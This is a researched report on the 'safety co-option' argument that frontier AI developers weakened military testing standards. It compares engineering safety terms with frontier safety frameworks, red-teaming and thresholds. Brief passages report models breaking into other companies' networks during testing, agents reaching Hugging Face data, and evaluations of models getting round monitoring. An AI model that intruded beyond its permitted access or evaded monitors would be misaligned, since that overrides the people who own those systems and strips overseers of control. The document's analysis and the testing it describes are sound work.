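# The safety co-option argument about frontier AI developers and defence work

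## Safety engineering, defence testing and frontier models

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) set out the safety co-option argument for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, took the word "safety" from engineering, applied it to preventing catastrophes, and gained a place in defence work without the evidence that engineers in that field have to produce.

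Before a crew may work near a software-controlled gun on a warship, for example, engineers must list the ways the gun could hurt someone by accident, estimate how bad each accident would be, record what they did about it, and test that the remedy works. If the software can fire the gun with nobody able to intervene, they must also analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code. An authorised official then accepts the remaining risk.

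When a company releases a chatbot, it usually publishes a system card. The card typically gives the model's scores on exams and programming tasks, reports whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and describes how often it refused harmful requests. The company chooses and runs most of these tests itself. Even careful tests of this kind don't show whether the model is fit to help aim a gun.

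### Hazard, risk and tolerable risk

Engineers use several everyday words in narrow senses. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines most of them. It is usually cited as Guide 51. Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the gun's ability to fire into the ship's own deckhouse. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the same hazard can carry a much larger risk on one ship than on another. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have taken measures to reduce it.

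The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". This is weaker than freedom from danger, and the drafters knew that the public understands the word differently. They advise against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds nothing, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The guide defines tolerable risk as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", so an engineer can estimate a risk but cannot determine from engineering alone whether it is tolerable.

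Khlaaf and Myers West divide that last idea in two, following the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person is willing to bear, whether or not they have ever put a figure on it. A risk threshold is the level above which somebody must act and below which the risk can be left as it is, and it has to be definite enough to design to.

Even when a system meets the threshold, many safety regimes also require its risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). British regulators read this as a duty to take each further measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A cheap interlock is therefore required even if the gun already passes, while a complete redesign that reduces risk only slightly may not be.

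### Failures on demand

Engineers often write the threshold for a protective function as a safety integrity level (SIL). Suppose the gun has an automatic cut-out that stops it firing whenever the barrel swings towards the deckhouse. Most of the time the cut-out doesn't need to act. A "demand" is an occasion when it does, because the gunner is firing and the barrel enters the forbidden arc. If the gun keeps firing, the cut-out has failed on demand. Khlaaf and Myers West give the levels as follows:

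| Level | Failures allowed, as a share of demands | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The last column is just one divided by the middle one. To choose a level, the engineer works backwards from the accident rate that people will tolerate, using

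accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

If the barrel enters the arc during firing about once a year, and the navy will tolerate one such hit in 5,000 years of service, then the cut-out may fail on at most 1 demand in 5,000. That is 0.02%, which calls for level 3. (The figures are invented; the order of the steps is the real one. For functions that work continuously, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead.)

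A chatbot's test score can be compared only loosely with the levels on this scale. A model that gets 95% of test questions right fails on 5% of them, which is in the range for level 1. But a test question counts as a demand only if the test resembles the situations in which the model will have to perform, and for most published benchmarks nobody has shown a resemblance to any military situation.

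### Hazard analysis, testing and the safety case

After setting a target for the cut-out, engineers still need justified confidence that the cut-out meets it. They call this "assurance" and build it from several kinds of work.

Hazard analysis is the search for ways things can go wrong. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its possible causes. If a ship's gun hit the deckhouse, the angle sensor could have given a false reading, a relay could have stuck, or the software could have held a map of the ship from before its last refit. Failure modes and effects analysis works forwards, from the failure of each part to its consequences. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the design with prompts such as "none", "more" or "late" to identify possible problems, such as a stop signal arriving late.

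TEVV is the defence abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, such as whether a naval gun's cut-out breaks the firing circuit within the stated time at every angle. Validation checks whether the system does its job in the conditions where it will be used, such as whether the gun can still hit its target without hitting its own ship when the ship is rolling and the crew is tired. A system can pass verification and fail validation, usually because the specification omitted something.

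A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular application in a particular operating environment. Its main claim might be that a certain gun is acceptably safe to fire from a certain class of ship. The argument for that claim lists the hazards, the remedy for each, and the test results. If the shipyard adds a new mast, the argument no longer covers the ship as it stands, and the engineers have to revisit it even though the gun has not changed. Khlaaf and Myers West rely heavily on this dependence on context when they argue that nobody can assess the safety of an AI model in general.

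### What the American military standard requires

The US Department of Defense has its own safety engineering standard, *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It applies to contracts and solicitations that cite it. Its eight steps are to document the safety approach, identify hazards, assess the risk of each, identify ways to reduce the risk, apply them, verify that the risk has fallen, obtain formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and monitor the system's risks for as long as it is in service.

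The assessment places each hazard on a grid of severity and probability. Severity has four grades, and the worst, "Catastrophic", covers any accident that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. Probability runs from "Frequent" down to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, with a further grade for hazards that the designers have eliminated. A possible death that is improbable still rates as a Medium risk. A hazard comes off the grid only when it is removed altogether, and training and warnings do not count as removal.

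Remedies are also ranked. The best is a design that eliminates the hazard, such as a gun mounted where it cannot point at the ship. The next best are design changes that lower the risk, followed by engineered devices like the cut-out, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone for hazards in the two worst grades of severity.

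The proper authority must sign for any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it, and the users' representative must formally concur if the risk is High or Serious. The standard defines "acceptable risk" as risk that the proper authority is willing to accept. It does not refer to the values of society, as Guide 51 does, and it has no ALARP rule. Instead, the programme reduces risk to "the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". This leaves military officials considerable discretion, which anyone who cites the old standards as a fixed bar should take into account.

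The standard treats software separately because, according to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. It therefore sets an amount of work instead of a failure percentage, depending on how bad the accident could be and how much control the software has. Where someone could die, the requirements are as follows:

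| Control category | What the software does | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The same |
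| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information for decisions, where avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator's action | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
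| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

A programme that skips the work in the first two rows must record the software's contribution to risk as High. Its manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal assessment so that an official can accept the High risk. An untested system can reach the field this way, but the official's decision will be documented.

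The table is also relevant to Khlaaf and Myers West's use of integrity levels as an example of a quantified threshold. The example is fine, but for software the Pentagon's general safety standard requires certain analyses rather than a threshold such as "99.99%". A frontier model could fall short of that requirement however well it scores.

MIL-STD-882E has changed a little since 2012. The original version already told engineers to consider the public. Hales (2023) reported in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that a September 2023 amendment added civilian harm from military operations. The policy behind the change was aimed at features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. A speaker at a 2023 conference of the NDIA, a defence industry association, pointed out that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning, though a revision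 was under way. The Pentagon has since produced other material, including a February 2025 guidebook on the developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, which is listed in DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The standard remains in use; an Air Force (2026) supplement dated 1 May still refers to its risk levels.

### Models without a specified use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of text, and often images, and then trains it further to follow instructions. The same model can translate a letter, find a bug in a program and summarise an intelligence report, and customers will find uses that the developer did not anticipate.

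This causes trouble at the first step of every process described above, because listing hazards requires an intended use. In MIL-STD-882E, a "system" has a designated function and a stated environment, and a model on its own has neither. Khlaaf and Myers West compare the situation with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

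An engineer can still assess the system built around the model, such as a tool that sorts maintenance reports for a fixed group of mechanics. Khlaaf and Myers West allow for this kind of assessment, and MIL-STD-882E counts off-the-shelf products as software like any other. The assessment is difficult in practice because the developer holds most of the information about the model's design. Even the developer cannot read a model's billions of numerical parameters as a reviewer reads code.

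Developers have their own ways of limiting harm. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often whether it could help with something dangerous. A refusal is a model declining a user's request. Developers train models to refuse, and often add separate filters that block requests or answers. A usage policy is the developer's published rules on what customers may do with the model. The developer enforces these rules through the contract and the threat of cutting off access, so the model itself may still carry out requests that the policy forbids.

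Much of this effort concerns deliberate misuse, which Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish from the hazards of a system in a specific context. The older discipline of safety engineering also covers misuse. ISO/IEC tell designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" alongside the intended use. They rank safe design first among protective measures, then guards, then information for users. In that ranking, a model's refusal looks most like a guard, and a usage policy looks most like information for users. ISO/IEC warn that guards can fail and that people may ignore instructions.

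### Decision support and weapons that select targets

Khlaaf and Myers West list decision support, intelligence, target acquisition and defence against drones among the uses that companies propose for these models. A decision-support system gives a person information or recommendations, and the person decides. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 instead covers autonomy in weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more help from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override but that don't need the operator's input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

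The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role and very little on how advanced the technology is. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon by this test. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the defence company Anduril's newer Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. Whether such a drone counts as autonomous depends on its owner's rules as much as on its engineering.

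There are also steps between advising and deciding. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a presentation from a Pentagon technical information centre, sets out a scale that runs from software that augments a person or assists a decision, through two grades of human-AI teaming, to AI decisions that a person can override and finally those that nobody can override. The presenters expected the military to seek release of systems at every level except the last.

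A language model that summarises reports for a targeting officer sits near the bottom of that scale. Under MIL-STD-882E it would still need safety work, probably at category 3 or 4, if a wrong summary could get someone killed by mistake. Software that picks targets and passes them to separate weapons is a harder case. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such software should count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right once it can select and engage targets without an operator, even if it runs only on a server. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and CSIS wanted the new text to classify such software this way.

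## What the co-option argument claims

Khlaaf and Myers West begin by contrasting AI with nuclear systems. During the Cold War, American politicians, regulators and technical experts worked out how much danger from nuclear systems the public should accept, and engineers then designed to those limits. No comparable process has set limits for AI. The paper argues that the companies that build the models, along with organisations that work on "AI safety", have instead been deciding for themselves how much risk is worth taking.

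According to a podcast introduction on the AI Now Institute's website, Khlaaf was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, while the company was working out how to assess the risks of its Codex coding tool. She is now the institute's chief AI scientist. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that the policy debate had focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and so missed how militaries were already using AI to gather intelligence and find targets.

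### From missing limits to military use

According to the 2025 paper, developers justify rapid military adoption by saying that the United States is in an AI race with China and that advanced AI could threaten human existence. The paper calls the race "purported" and the existential risk "speculative". Its main objection is to how these claims affect cost-benefit reasoning. If losing the race would be a disaster, spending a year on testing seems more dangerous than deploying a model that sometimes mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

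Developers describe their own checks with terms that defence officials already know, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". These checks differ from the ones officials know by those names, and proponents of the co-option argument consider them much weaker. They call this substitution "safety revisionism".

The paper warns that revised terms can mislead "duty holders", the defence name for people responsible for managing risk. In an invented example, an officer has to approve a tool that summarises intercepted messages. The file contains a document called a safety case, so the officer assumes that somebody has listed the ways the tool could get the wrong people killed and has tested the remedies. Nobody has done this work, and the document instead argues that the underlying model is unlikely to cause a large-scale catastrophe. The officer approves the tool because of the mistaken assumption.

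The paper's subtitle calls the outcome a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which the United States fields poorly tested models to avoid falling behind China, and the weaknesses of those models then give China an opening. For example, military systems may share data and components with commercial models, so an attacker who tampers with public training data might affect a military system without accessing a military network. The paper also predicts that the damage will spread beyond defence, because civilian and military safety standards influence each other. Low safety standards for targeting software could become a precedent for policing or the power grid.

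The authors do not argue against having AI in the armed forces. They mostly argue from the Pentagon's own interests and ask it to keep its existing standards while governments bring together legislatures, courts and civil society to set limits for AI, which they admit can take decades. The AI Now Institute went further in an earlier post. It said there seemed to be no evidence of good answers to many basic questions, such as whether anyone can validate these systems to the level that safety-critical work needs, and it took this as support for a moratorium on military uses until there was such evidence.

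### The six premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier developers and the organisations around them came to use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe.
2. Warnings about catastrophe presented the models as powerful enough to decide a contest between states, and the developers as the people who best understood the risks.
3. That standing helped the developers win defence work and a say in how to evaluate their models.
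4. The assurance that the military asked of these models fell below what other defence systems had to provide.
5. The new meaning of safety, the warnings and the developers' standing contributed to that fall.
6. The fall harms national security and civilians, and it leaves companies to decide how much harm is acceptable.

The numbering is this report's. Most of the paper deals with vocabulary, inadequate evaluation and the resulting harm, and much less of it covers how developers won access (premise 3). The paper cites a partnership between OpenAI and the weapons company Anduril, and it objects to military initiatives that let developers shape the evaluation of their own models, but it gives no example of an official choosing a supplier because of that supplier's warnings.

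The claim about warnings (premise 2) does not require the warnings to be false, because an accurate warning can raise a company's standing at least as much as a false one. This helps the argument, since the paper's treatment of dangerous capabilities as speculative is now outdated. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, according to an article in The Intercept excerpted by the AI Now Institute. Accuracy matters more for the claim about harm (premise 6). If the danger or the race is real, speed might be worth some extra accidents, and the argument would then need to show that the harm from those accidents outweighs the benefit of speed.

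To show that assurance fell (premise 4), one has to compare the military's requirements for a frontier model with those it would have set for other software doing the same job. The comparison is less simple than the paper suggests, since MIL-STD-882E already lets an official accept a High risk after a formal assessment. Officials might have skipped the usual analysis, or done it and accepted more risk than before. The paper mainly alleges that they skipped it, and says that Pentagon pilots used general capability evaluations in place of tests for a particular job. In later comments on the Pentagon's frontier AI awards, reproduced by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf noted that some experimental and research contracts might not need testing or risk assessments. She thought these awards did need them, because the announcement mentioned using the models for "critical national security challenges".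 A missing test is therefore stronger evidence that assurance fell when soldiers are relying on the tool than when a laboratory is trying it out.

The causal claim (premise 5) is the hardest to establish. The paper describes several ways the developers' influence could have weakened testing standards: a sense of urgency could persuade officials to accept less testing, familiar words could mislead them about how much testing had taken place, and developers could help write the evaluations. But the Pentagon might have cut testing for any supplier because it wanted commercial software quickly. If a company that said little about catastrophe got the same contract on the same terms, that would be evidence for this simpler explanation.

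The paper also quotes a remark that is awkward for its argument. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The paper argues that Vance could dismiss safety only because talk of alignment and speculative capabilities had separated the word from things he wanted, such as reliable power plants. That may be right, but if the word had lost its prestige with the administration, it is harder to see how it helped developers win that administration's contracts. Perhaps the officials who approve systems took safety more seriously than the politicians above them. Or perhaps the claimed power of the models impressed the administration, and the developers' reputation for safety added little.

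The harm in premise 6 has separate parts that need different evidence. Harm to security and civilians depends on models failing or on enemies exploiting them. The objection to companies deciding how much harm is acceptable would apply even to a model that worked perfectly, because it rests on Starr's view that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave that decision to others.

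### What the developers intended

The word "co-option" suggests intent. In a strong version of the argument, developers adopted or kept the language of safety to get defence work on easy terms. In a weak version, the language had this effect whatever anyone intended. A researcher who sincerely fears engineered pandemics and writes careful tests for that danger could still contribute to the officer's mistake about the message-summarising tool.

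The paper's central statement, that shifted risk thresholds weaken safety engineering "purposely or inadvertently", is compatible with either version. Elsewhere the paper is less careful. It calls the arms race a "pretense" and refers to claims that "intend to signal compliance" with defence thresholds. *Mind the Gap* also left motive open, allowing that the neglect of military intelligence and targeting in AI policy might be a tactic or an oversight. Proving that the developers were sincere would therefore answer some of the paper's rhetoric but not its main argument.

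The strong version needs evidence of what people inside the companies were thinking. Internal messages, strategy papers or testimony would be enough if they showed staff discussing safety language as a way to win military contracts or avoid military tests. A company's profit is not enough, because people can profit from beliefs they sincerely hold. Nor is a policy reversal, since a company may change its policy on defence work for other reasons, including its leaders' sincere belief that a rival state is catching up.

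For the weak version, the most useful evidence would come from the buyers. Procurement files might show that officials cited a developer's reputation for safety, or its capability evaluations, as a reason to award a contract or waive a test. The order of events also matters, because a reputation cannot explain access that the developer gained before it had that reputation. Comparing these contracts with those of suppliers that lacked such a reputation would show whether it made any difference.

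The weak version is easier to defend, but it is still a causal claim. If that claim were false, the Pentagon might still be using badly tested models, which would be a serious problem. The remedy would then be to change procurement rules and testing budgets, and disputes about the meaning of "safety" would matter much less.

### Related charges against AI companies

Several other accusations sound like safety co-option, and critics sometimes make them together. One can be true without the others being true, and evidence for one may not support another.

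*Safetywashing* means making a company or its work look more concerned with safety than it is. For example, a company might announce a large budget for safety research and spend most of it on making its models more capable. That would mislead the public, but the company would not have claimed to meet an engineering standard, and no official would have relaxed one. Khlaaf has made this charge as well. After Anthropic amended a core safety principle, she said in remarks reproduced by the AI Now Institute that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The 2025 paper instead uses "veneer of safety" to describe military systems that win approval because they appear to comply with safety standards.

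*Regulatory capture* occurs when public rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Myers West has pointed out, in a remark reproduced by the AI Now Institute, that OpenAI tended to call for regulation of artificial general intelligence, or of models above some threshold, which would leave out everything it was already selling. If legislators agreed to such a rule, the company would have captured part of the regulation without borrowing anything from safety engineering. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) describes a standards body that the biggest AI companies were working on in September 2026. A similar worry would apply if governments adopted its standards.

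*Securitisation* is the treatment of an issue as a security threat, which can make secrecy and exceptional measures seem justified. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a narrower focus, because security usually implies an adversary, while safety also covers things that are simply faulty. The new name is a mild example of securitisation, but it would be a poor example of co-option, because the government dropped the word "safety", whose authority it was supposedly borrowing.

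The *general critique of arms-race talk* holds that such talk makes countries hostile and hasty. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Shazeda Ahmed traced much of the AI safety field to American anti-China sentiment and the fear that China will build artificial general intelligence first. Her criticism would still apply if both countries were racing to field thoroughly tested weapons, but the co-option argument would not. Khlaaf and Myers West present this difference as their contribution, writing that earlier critics had examined how race talk affects geopolitics and regulation but not how it affects the risk thresholds engineers work to.

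### Other critics and Khlaaf's later statements

Sources outside AI Now also support the claim about the meaning of safety. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that a narrow focus on human extinction sidelines safety and systems engineers. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) found the older meaning in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with independent audits, limits on data use, and harms such as discrimination. *The Co-opting of Safety*, an episode of the podcast muckrAIkers, accuses technology companies of co-opting the word, but its leading example is the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", which is unrelated to weapons testing.

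Others make part of the claim about warnings and influence. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed. According to Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care. Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, told the Guardian in September 2026 that doomsday warnings had let companies pose as the only ones able to solve problems they had created, according to a summary in the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. The full argument, which extends from the meaning of a word to the testing of military software, still comes mostly from Khlaaf and her colleagues.

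Khlaaf has often repeated the argument, with varying emphasis. When the paper came out, she complained in a statement from the AI Now Institute that the push for military AI was putting life-or-death decisions in the hands of people with "little public accountability". In Decoder's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money* (2025), the discussion moved to why AI companies had turned to military work. She has also come close to the strong version, in a comment that the AI Now Institute reproduces. She said the race with China "is now being used" to boost the technology industry and avert scrutiny of the safety and security of military AI, but did not specify who was using it.

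In 2026, with the United States at war with Iran, Khlaaf spoke more about whether the models work. In March, Amanpour and Company's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026) introduced her as a critic of AI's reliability in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. In June, an episode of Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says Kill* again discussed an industry that wants to "redefine and shrink" safety engineering. By September she was arguing in Nature that AI companies need the independent oversight that aviation and banking have. When OpenAI's agents reached data at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, others saw a sign of dangerously capable AI, but she told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before then.

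Of these later interviews, the one with The Intercept is the most useful for testing the argument because it concerned the Pentagon's own contracts. The contracts scheduled the companies to provide "risk forecasting" and stated that "frontier AI labs have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Khlaaf called the companies' reporting on the risks of their own products a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". The wording is good evidence that the Pentagon regarded developers as experts on risk, as premise 2 states. It does not show whether they owed that reputation to their warnings about catastrophe or simply to having built the models. A buyer can also ask a supplier to forecast risks and still run its own tests on the product.

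## How the meaning of AI safety changed

The co-option argument's first premise is that frontier developers came to use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. Dated documents allow a fairly direct test of this, though developers have revised some of them in important ways since the critics quoted them.

The engineering sense of "safety" is much older than the AI industry. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), other British industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In each industry, "safety" meant keeping a particular plant, platform or building from hurting people.

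Machine-learning researchers at first used "safety" in a similar way. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was about accidents. They asked, for example, how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to finish sooner, or how to keep a robot trained in an office from doing something dangerous in a factory. A safety engineer would recognise both as hazards of a machine doing a job. Later work on catastrophic risk cites the paper, including *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). AI researchers were still using the engineering approach in 2022, when Khlaaf and four co-authors adapted hazard analysis to models that write code.

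The change is clearest in the policies that developers began to publish in 2023. Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covered "severe risks that may arise from powerful capabilities of future foundation models". *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described risks "beyond those posed by present-day models", so the framework was not mainly about faults in products already on sale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

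In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" refers to the worst potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a lower threshold of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, from an influential 2024 proposal for AI safety cases. In the military standard MIL-STD-882E, one possible death is enough for the "Catastrophic" grade. A mistaken air strike that killed a family would therefore meet the military definition but fall far below the other two thresholds.

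### A model that transcribes intercepted calls

Suppose an army unit intercepts phone calls in Arabic. A general-purpose model transcribes and translates them, and an analyst searches the text for names and places. Some of the findings go to officers who choose targets. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Israeli forces have used such models on intercepted calls in Gaza, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic.

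Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company would test whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, and whether it could greatly speed up AI research or get round basic oversight. For each danger, the company has set one or more capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a significant or severe risk. A model that reaches none of them is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment", on the reasoning that it lacks the abilities needed to contribute much to a disaster. That is a sensible way to judge the risk of disaster, but a model that passes because it is bad at chemistry may also be bad at other tasks, such as understanding Arabic.

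A hazard analysis would cover the ways a transcript could contribute to an accident, such as a strike on the wrong house. The two methods look for different failures:

| Failure | Catastrophic-capability evaluation | Hazard analysis of the transcription system |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "he is coming" when the caller said "he is not coming" | No | Yes |
| Fills a burst of static with a plausible sentence | No | Yes |
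| Handles broadcast Arabic but not a rural dialect | No | Yes |
| Delivers the transcript after the meeting it mentions | No | Yes |
| Gives a user workable help with a nerve agent | Yes | Unlikely, unless analysts can type in their own requests |
| Gets round the people or software monitoring it | Tests whether it could | Only if the team thinks to list it |

"Yes" means only that the method looks for the failure. A careless team can miss anything.

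The hazard analysis would also lead to remedies outside the model. The unit could require a linguist to listen to the original recording before a name goes to a targeting officer, or have the software mark unclear words instead of filling them in. Testers could use recordings from the actual phone network. A developer working alone could do little of this, because it doesn't control the phones or the analysts.

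Critics make this point by drawing a comparison with type certification, the approval of a particular aircraft design. The comparison is more favourable to developers than it first appears, because American regulators also certify engines separately. But an engine must meet its own requirements, and the aircraft maker must still show that the whole aircraft is airworthy with that engine installed. A developer could fill the engine maker's role by supplying error rates for several Arabic dialects at stated noise levels, but a low score on bioweapons would not help anyone approve the transcription tool.

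### Safety cases

In a safety case for the transcription tool, an engineer would argue that it is acceptably safe for the specific calls and dialects it handles, given the analysts who use it and their rules for checking the audio. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that, for the models of the time, developers could instead argue that a model was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.

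Khlaaf and Myers West focus on a line in the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework: "A robustness target is set based on a safety case". They think this gets the order wrong, because engineers set the target first and then write the safety case to show that the system meets it. A developer that derives the target from its own safety case in effect chooses the standard it has to meet.

That criticism was fair to the text, but Google DeepMind had already replaced it with the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February 2025, two months before the critics' paper. Version 3.1, from April 2026, no longer contains the line. It describes a safety case as "an assessable argument" showing how the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, which is much closer to engineering usage.

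Google DeepMind prepares a safety case only when a model reaches a capability level the company defines as "critical", so our transcription model might never have one. A safety case may also take account of what other companies have released. If a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, one more release may add little danger. This reasoning makes some sense for dangerous instructions that a criminal could get elsewhere, but it doesn't justify errors such as a wrong name in a transcript.

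Anthropic has largely stopped using the term "safety case". It described the October 2024 revision of its policy as partly "inspired by safety case methodologies". The current policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" about particular dangers, for example that small teams using their products will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

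Safety engineers also criticise the timing of frontier safety cases. Feakins and colleagues found that these cases concentrate on release, when the developer argues that its tests found nothing dangerous. They write that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Google DeepMind now says that it assesses risk throughout development and may update a safety case after release, which answers part of the criticism.

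The traditional safety case is also unproven. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that it works, and that it can degenerate into paperwork. A review raised the paperwork problem after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. If the military accepted a frontier safety case, it would lose the obligation to think through one particular use, though even a traditional safety case ensures such thinking only if people take it seriously.

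### Red-teaming

In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers more often use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model produce harmful output, after which they strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic lists red-teaming among its ways of "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round those safeguards.

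Khlaaf and Myers West think the developers probably wanted a different technique for evaluating hazards, known as boundary or stress testing. Testers would run calls through the transcription model with more and more static, or with two people talking at once, and record the point at which the transcripts became unreliable. A jailbreak tester would instead try to get the model to explain nerve agents. A traditional red team would also be useful. Its members could hold misleading phone conversations, knowing that the army was listening, and see whether the analysts noticed.

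The older meaning of red-teaming still appears in the developers' own documents, which the critics do not mention. Google DeepMind lists "advanced red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries" among possible measures against the theft of its models. Anthropic plans to use red-teaming to test its methods for auditing models, which is also close to the traditional purpose. A military buyer told only "we red-teamed the model" could not tell which of these exercises the developer meant, and none of them would necessarily involve a noisy phone line.

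### Thresholds

AI developers usually base their thresholds on what a model can do, whereas engineers base risk thresholds on how often harm happens and how severe it is. In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends partly on probability, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for it.

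For the transcription tool, an engineer could do a rough calculation. Suppose the unit processes 2,000 calls a day, each containing one name that matters, and the model gets 1 name in 200 wrong. That makes 10 wrong names a day. If linguists catch nine out of ten, then

2,000 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 1 wrong name a day

reaches a targeting officer. (These figures are invented.) Someone with the authority to do so must then decide whether one a day is tolerable, and if it isn't, the engineers know roughly how much better the model or the checking has to be. A capability threshold offers nothing to compare the figure with.

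Capability thresholds resemble risk thresholds in that crossing them is supposed to trigger action. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Feakins and colleagues see a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels here. They suggest that the industry develop standards for each hazard behind the levels, but note that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

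Recent revisions have moved further from numerical targets. In 2024 Google DeepMind described one tier of safeguards as "aimed at keeping numbers of incidents below a prespecified amount". It never published the amount, but this was still the kind of target an engineer would set. Version 3.1 omits this target, and the company says that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic has likewise stopped setting fixed lists of controls for future models, because it found them too rigid. It accepts that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed the new public risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

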